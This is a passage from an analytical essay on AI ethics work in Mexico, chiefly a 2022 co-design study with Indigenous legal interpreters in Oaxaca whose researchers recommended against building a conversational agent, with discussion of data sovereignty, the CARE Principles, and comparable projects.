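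Another objection, a political one, is that literacy shifts responsibility from developers and regulators to individuals. If people are expected to protect themselves by understanding AI, the harm a system does can look like their own failure to learn. The Council's footnote is open to this objection because it refers to people deciding how they want to deal with AI. In hiring and court proceedings, two of the Council's own examples, job applicants and defendants whose judges consult risk scores rarely get to decide that.

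The definition is a partial answer, because if literacy is a right, the state has a duty to provide it and nobody is at fault for lacking it. The Council also argued that ignorance of AI makes it harder for people to get justice and compensation when a system harms them. It cites a supporting case from 2020, when the British government abandoned exam grades produced by an algorithm after students protested. But those students knew that an algorithm had set their grades and could compare the results with their teachers' assessments, while a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that an algorithm was involved and has no other assessment for comparison.

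Algorithmic literacy is far more useful where the law already requires employers to disclose automated decisions. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 people, and one in ten of those who know that software made the decision complains. A literacy course raises that rate to four in ten. If the employer informs only 50 of the people rejected, the course increases the number of complaints from 5 to 20. If the employer must inform everyone, the course increases it from 100 to 400.

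The IFT could run courses, but the powers the Council cited didn't let it impose such a rule on employers. It's unfair to blame the Council for recommending education, though it could have said more plainly that education wouldn't be enough. The next Council went further and recommended that the IFT apply UNESCO's principles on the ethics of AI within its own remit. Lucía Ojeda and Eurídice Palma, the two councillors who proposed that work, wanted it to cover good practice and, where appropriate, regulation. Both had voted for Trejo's recommendation the year before.

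## When a project decides against AI: the Indigenous interpreters' study

In 2022, Trejo was leading an attempt to build an AI tool for the interpreters who help speakers of Indigenous languages in Mexican courts. Her collaborator was Ivan Meza Ruiz, a UNAM researcher who works on translation software for these languages. They eventually recommended against building the tool.

The project's UNAM web page, *Co-designing technology with indigenous interpreters*, lists the two as co-leaders. Hamlet Antonio García Zúñiga, a linguist at Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History, advised them. Gaby León Ortiz, a Mixtec interpreter, was their link to CEPIADET, an Indigenous organisation in Oaxaca that offers legal advice, defence and translation. The A+ Alliance paid for the work.

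### A right without enough interpreters

Since 2001 Mexico's constitution has given Indigenous people the right, in any trial, to an interpreter and a defender who know their language and culture. The 2020 census counted 7,364,645 people over the age of three who spoke one of the country's 364 recognised Indigenous language variants, according to Trejo, García Zúñiga and colleagues, in *Cuando la IA no es la solución*, the longer Spanish version of *When AI is not the solution*. A 2014 count found 555 legal interpreters, 92 certified and 463 accredited. That averages about three interpreters for every two variants, but they were unevenly spread because the count covered the better-known languages, such as Zapotec, Maya and Nahuatl.

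The almost 40-fold rise the article reports, from 14 in 2007 to 555, means little because the government document it quotes for the earlier figure counts bilingual public defenders, who are lawyers. Prison figures show the shortage more clearly. In Oaxaca in 2012, about 91% of Indigenous inmates had gone through their proceedings without an interpreter.

Interpreters have little reason to stay in the work. Courts often find them through friends instead of the official register, call them at short notice and give them no time to study the case. If a hearing starts two hours late and lasts ten minutes, the court pays them only for the ten minutes.

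### The idea the team dropped first

The project grew out of an online conference on digital self-determination that Trejo helped organise in late 2021. García Zúñiga and Elena García, of CEPIADET, both argued there that access to justice was one of the main problems facing Indigenous people in Mexico.

The team first planned a tool to identify the language of a person in custody. García Zúñiga had done this himself. Five to ten everyday words, such as those for "sun", "water" and "egg", are enough to identify a language in the Mayan family. The words differ between languages, so each answer narrows the possibilities, first to a division of the family, then to a branch and finally to a group. Without such a check, an official who thinks there is only one Maya language might call an interpreter for any of 32.

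CEPIADET thought the tool would be useful but saw two problems: the authorities would have to adopt it, and knowing someone's language wouldn't provide an interpreter who speaks it. The team decided to help the interpreters directly instead. It also wanted Indigenous organisations to control the technology and its data, which they could not do with a tool that depended on the government.

A tool run by the courts might still have helped defendants who spoke no Spanish, but the team put Indigenous control ahead of that benefit. The same priority later determined what happened to its second design.

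### The conversational agent

The second design was a conversational agent, a program that people use through dialogue. Interpreters would use it in Spanish to look up details of their assignments, report problems such as discrimination, and build shared resources such as a glossary of legal terms. Their organisations would receive the combined reports, with identities removed, and use them to argue for better policy.

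An interpreter who had waited two hours for ten minutes' pay, for example, could report it to the agent. One complaint is easy for a court to dismiss, but CEPIADET could do more with 200. The agent would also help expand the glossary by asking one interpreter for a term and others to comment on the definition. An administrator would then decide whether to add it.

Trejo and colleagues also hoped the data would reveal which languages lacked certified interpreters. The agent was less suited to that, because the data would contain no reports for a language with no interpreters or for one whose interpreters ignored the agent. Trejo had described the same problem to Ábrego, that a system cannot check what its data omit.

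The team completed only the first of three planned stages: a conceptual design with a feasibility study, then a prototype, then deployment.

### Indigenous data and the CARE Principles

The article defines Indigenous data as information from or about Indigenous people that is digital or could be digitised. This includes stories and textiles as well as statistics. Indigenous data sovereignty is Indigenous peoples' control over such data.

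The size of Mexico's Indigenous population depends on the criterion used to count it. Censuses have changed their criteria since 1895, but they have always used language. About 7.4 million people speak an Indigenous language, 11.8 million live in an Indigenous household, and just over 23 million identify as Indigenous. A government that counts only speakers therefore plans for less than a third of those who identify as Indigenous.

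Participants in the project's workshops gave two examples of why control matters. In one community, the health centre's government budget included money for printer ink but not for the water tank the centre needed, so residents paid for the tank themselves. Another community held an assembly during the COVID-19 pandemic to count who wanted a vaccine. It gave the figures to health workers and got its doses before nearby communities did.

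The team based its procedures on the CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed for the use of Indigenous data.

| Principle | What it asks for | What the team did or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples should benefit from the data. | Planned to give interpreters' groups the system, with training, technical support and infrastructure |
| Authority to control | Communities have rights over their data and should decide how others use them. | Wrote consent forms and data-handling rules, and invited participants to comment on the results |
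| Responsibility | Those who use the data must explain how they do so and show who benefits. | Set out roles and the budget in a draft protocol, paid participants, and made nine videos in which interpreters describe their work in their own languages |
| Ethics | Projects must address inequalities of power and include the communities concerned. | Included León Ortiz in the research team, and taught participants about AI and data before asking for their views |

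A research team can do most of these things by itself, but collective benefit required somebody to take over the system.

### Two days in Oaxaca

The workshops took place on 7 and 8 October 2022 at the offices of Oaxaca's human rights ombudsman and lasted seven hours in total. The first afternoon was about conversational agents, and the next day's session covered data sovereignty and gender.

Trejo and colleagues list nine participants, whom they chose on CEPIADET's recommendation. The participants spoke six languages between them and had one to eight years' experience. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank these nine interpreters along with a tenth, León Ortiz.

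The participants knew assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and many used a phone instead of a computer. They wanted an agent that could tell them what kind of hearing they were going to, how to reach a prison and what the trip would cost. They also wanted contract templates, news of changes in the law, help tracking late payments and a way to share their experiences, including those of discrimination.

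The interpreters did not expect to help develop the technology or to produce shared knowledge with it. Statistics on their profession were not a priority for them either, although CEPIADET wanted such data. Interpreting was not their main job, and they did it to support their communities and keep their languages alive.

For the gender session, the team split the participants into women and men. In 2020 Trejo had called binary classification a form of systemic violence. A footnote in the English article acknowledges the limits of the split and gives the group's make-up as the reason for it.

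Most of the women thought they had faced discrimination because they were Indigenous, not because they were women. But they also described obstacles that the men did not report, such as families who thought the work was too dangerous for them and difficulty arranging childcare when they travelled. One said that people who had understood her in earlier meetings later refused her as an interpreter, claiming they couldn't understand her.

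The women also reported a serious abuse by some authorities that couldn't or wouldn't pay for interpreting. These authorities had defendants give up their right to an interpreter, and had the interpreter sign a statement that the defendant spoke Spanish well enough. Anyone who later used the court's files to measure the need for interpreters would find no need in those cases.

The men said their gender didn't affect their work, then argued that men were under more pressure and that women got more opportunities. The Spanish version openly criticises these answers, noting that the men tended to recognise a gender problem only where there was physical violence. The English article reports their views more gently and leaves this criticism out.

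### The argument for not building

The team's reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. An AI system for interpreters should respect co-design, digital autonomy and data sovereignty.
2. The proposed agent could do so only if interpreters were willing to keep contributing to it and had an organisation able to run it.
3. The workshops found neither.
4. The team should therefore not build the agent for the time being.

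The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the first step. Someone who cared only about whether interpreters got useful information could accept all the workshops' findings and still build the agent. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center announcement of Trejo's 2023 seminar makes the conclusion conditional, calling AI the wrong tool for the problem if the technology had to follow the chosen principles at every stage.

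The second step combines two requirements, that interpreters contribute to the agent and that one of their groups be able to run it. The lack of an operator is the stronger reason for stopping. Interpreters would have to contribute if the agent was to build a glossary or gather statistics, but not if it only gave directions to a prison or news of a legal reform. The team could have dropped the shared resources and kept the functions that participants had asked for. But even this smaller agent would need someone to run it, and if no interpreters' group could, control would stay with the researchers or pass to an outside company.

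The study also explains this reason the least. CEPIADET had staff, experience and an interest in the data, but the article concludes that, for now, neither the interpreters nor their organisations had a structure that could take on the necessary roles. It doesn't say which roles CEPIADET couldn't fill, or what money and training it would have needed to fill them.

Instead of the agent, the team suggested online forums or messaging platforms where interpreters could talk to one another directly, and wikis for glossaries and language maps. A wiki, like the agent, depends on people being willing to write its content. But an empty wiki costs little, and a forum might help create the community that the agent needed from the start. The directions and legal updates could go on a web page that one person could maintain.

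### How much the workshops could show

Nine people from one organisation's network cannot represent Mexico's legal interpreters. Four of the nine did not list justice among their fields of work, although the project was about the courts. The team limits its findings to the groups it worked with.

A more serious problem is that the participants may not have understood what they were turning down. On the second day, the team asked them how the project could respect data sovereignty and what part they might play in it. But the participants were still unsure what a conversational agent was, what this one would look like and how much work it would require, so the team spent the time answering questions. Their uncertainty was a good reason not to volunteer to help run the system. A rough prototype, even one with a researcher typing the replies, would have given them something to judge.

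But a prototype can create pressure to continue. Building one would have used more of the team's grant, and participants might have praised it out of politeness. Stopping early also saved the interpreters from spending more time on a system they had not asked for.

The co-design was incomplete. The A+ Alliance had settled the research products and their licences in advance, so the interpreters couldn't negotiate them. The team also replaced a planned workshop on the draft collaboration agreement with the one on data sovereignty, because it thought participants needed to know more about data before they could negotiate as equals. The reason was sensible, but the team postponed the talks to the second stage and then cancelled that stage. The interpreters therefore never agreed the terms of the project, even though it was about their own control.

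CEPIADET had more influence than the interpreters because its objections ended the first plan. Karla Prudencio, who works with rural and Indigenous communities on connectivity, described a stricter approach in a January 2023 conversation with Trejo and Meza Ruiz, organised by Derechos Digitales. Her organisation goes to communities only when they call. Trejo's project began with a problem that a CEPIADET member raised, but the researchers proposed using AI to solve it.

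### Do projects that stop go unreported?

The English article argues that the literature on ethical AI is biased because it reports only systems that somebody goes on to develop. If ten teams try co-design and the four that give up don't publish, readers will think co-design always leads to a working system. The concern is reasonable, but the article gives no count of abandoned projects.

The funder's own network, the Feminist AI Research Network, would be a good place to start counting projects that stopped. It has supported projects since 2020, under the leadership of the organisation Women at the Table and two technology institutes, one in Monterrey and one in Costa Rica. The Costa Rican institute helped to manage the funds, according to *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction* (Sanabria, Schmidt and Garita, 2025). Someone with the full list of grants could check which projects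 stopped and whether they published anything.

The network may be unusually open to such results. In *Towards a feminist framework for AI development*, a guide written with the network's support in early 2022, Derechos Digitales tells teams to check whether an AI system is the best way to meet a community's needs. The A+ Alliance later included the guide in its programme *&lt; Incubating Feminist AI &gt; From paper to prototype*, to develop it through workshops. Trejo's team therefore had less reason to hide its decision than a company that had promised investors a product.

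Others have published doubts about building AI for language access. Language Interaction Lab (2026) studied patients in the United States health system who speak little English and found that translation was only part of their difficulty. Many could not read in any language, and some immigrants avoided systems that might expose their data. The lab concluded that AI "may not be the solution". Norton (2025), in *AI and Indigenous Language Access. Magic cure or arrogance?*, argues that AI has little practical value for Indigenous interpreting because the languages lack the huge datasets it needs. Norton owns an interpreting company and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The argument also doesn't apply to Trejo's agent, which would have worked in Spanish.

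### Where building went ahead

AymurAI is a tool that helps criminal court officials publish data on gender-based violence. Its designers shared the Mexican team's feminist aims and suspicion of technical fixes, but still built the tool. They planned to work with courts in Argentina and Mexico. Ivana Feldfeber of the organisation DataGénero wrote a chapter on AymurAI in Derechos Digitales' *Latin America in a Glimpse 2024* (2024).

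The difference fits the Mexican team's reasoning. AymurAI works on court rulings, which judges write anyway, so it doesn't need volunteers to supply data. Courts also have permanent staff who can use it. But AymurAI therefore depends on the authorities, which Trejo's team wanted to avoid when it gave up the language-identification tool. AymurAI's designers accepted that dependence to make the courts more open. Accepting it might also have been worthwhile to help defendants whose language nobody could identify.

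Some Indigenous groups in Mexico do want AI. In March 2025, 47 digital activists who spoke more than 20 Indigenous languages met in Mexico City for a forum on AI, according to Rising Voices' *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination*. They called for search engines, voice agents and automatic translation in their languages, controlled by their communities and independent of large companies. They also worried about surveillance, environmental damage and the extraction of ancestral knowledge. One participant, Verónica Aguilar, feared that AI would repeat the folkloric image of Indigenous people found in the older material it is trained on.

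The forum is consistent with the Oaxaca study. Everyone at the forum already ran a digital project for an Indigenous language, while the interpreters fitted court work around other jobs. Activists like these could supply the commitment the Oaxaca team failed to find, but they would still need money and technical staff to run a voice agent for years.

Tools of this kind were still rare in 2025. In *Resignificando la tecnología para las lenguas indígenas*, Fernández Sabido and Peniche Sabido (2025) reviewed the effects of technology on Indigenous languages, with an emphasis on Mexico. They found that technology from outside often harms the languages it is meant to help, while tools that communities make themselves work better. In their table of examples, which runs from writing to AI, the row for AI made within Indigenous communities contains only a question mark. That may understate what existed,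 since the forum heard about Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that uses technology to revive its language.

### After the study

There is no sign that the team returned to the agent or that anyone set up the proposed forums and wikis. Few published works appear to criticize or use the study. Fernández Sabido and Peniche Sabido cite other work by Meza Ruiz in their footnotes but not this project, though it took place in Mexico and is directly relevant to their argument for participatory design.

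The technology has also changed since the decision. In 2022 a team needed specialists to build a conversational agent, whereas a small organisation can now set one up on an existing language model with much less effort. CEPIADET might find it easier to run one now, but if it used an outside company's model, the interpreters' reports could pass through that company's computers. Running an openly available model on CEPIADET's own machines would avoid this, but somebody would have to maintain them.
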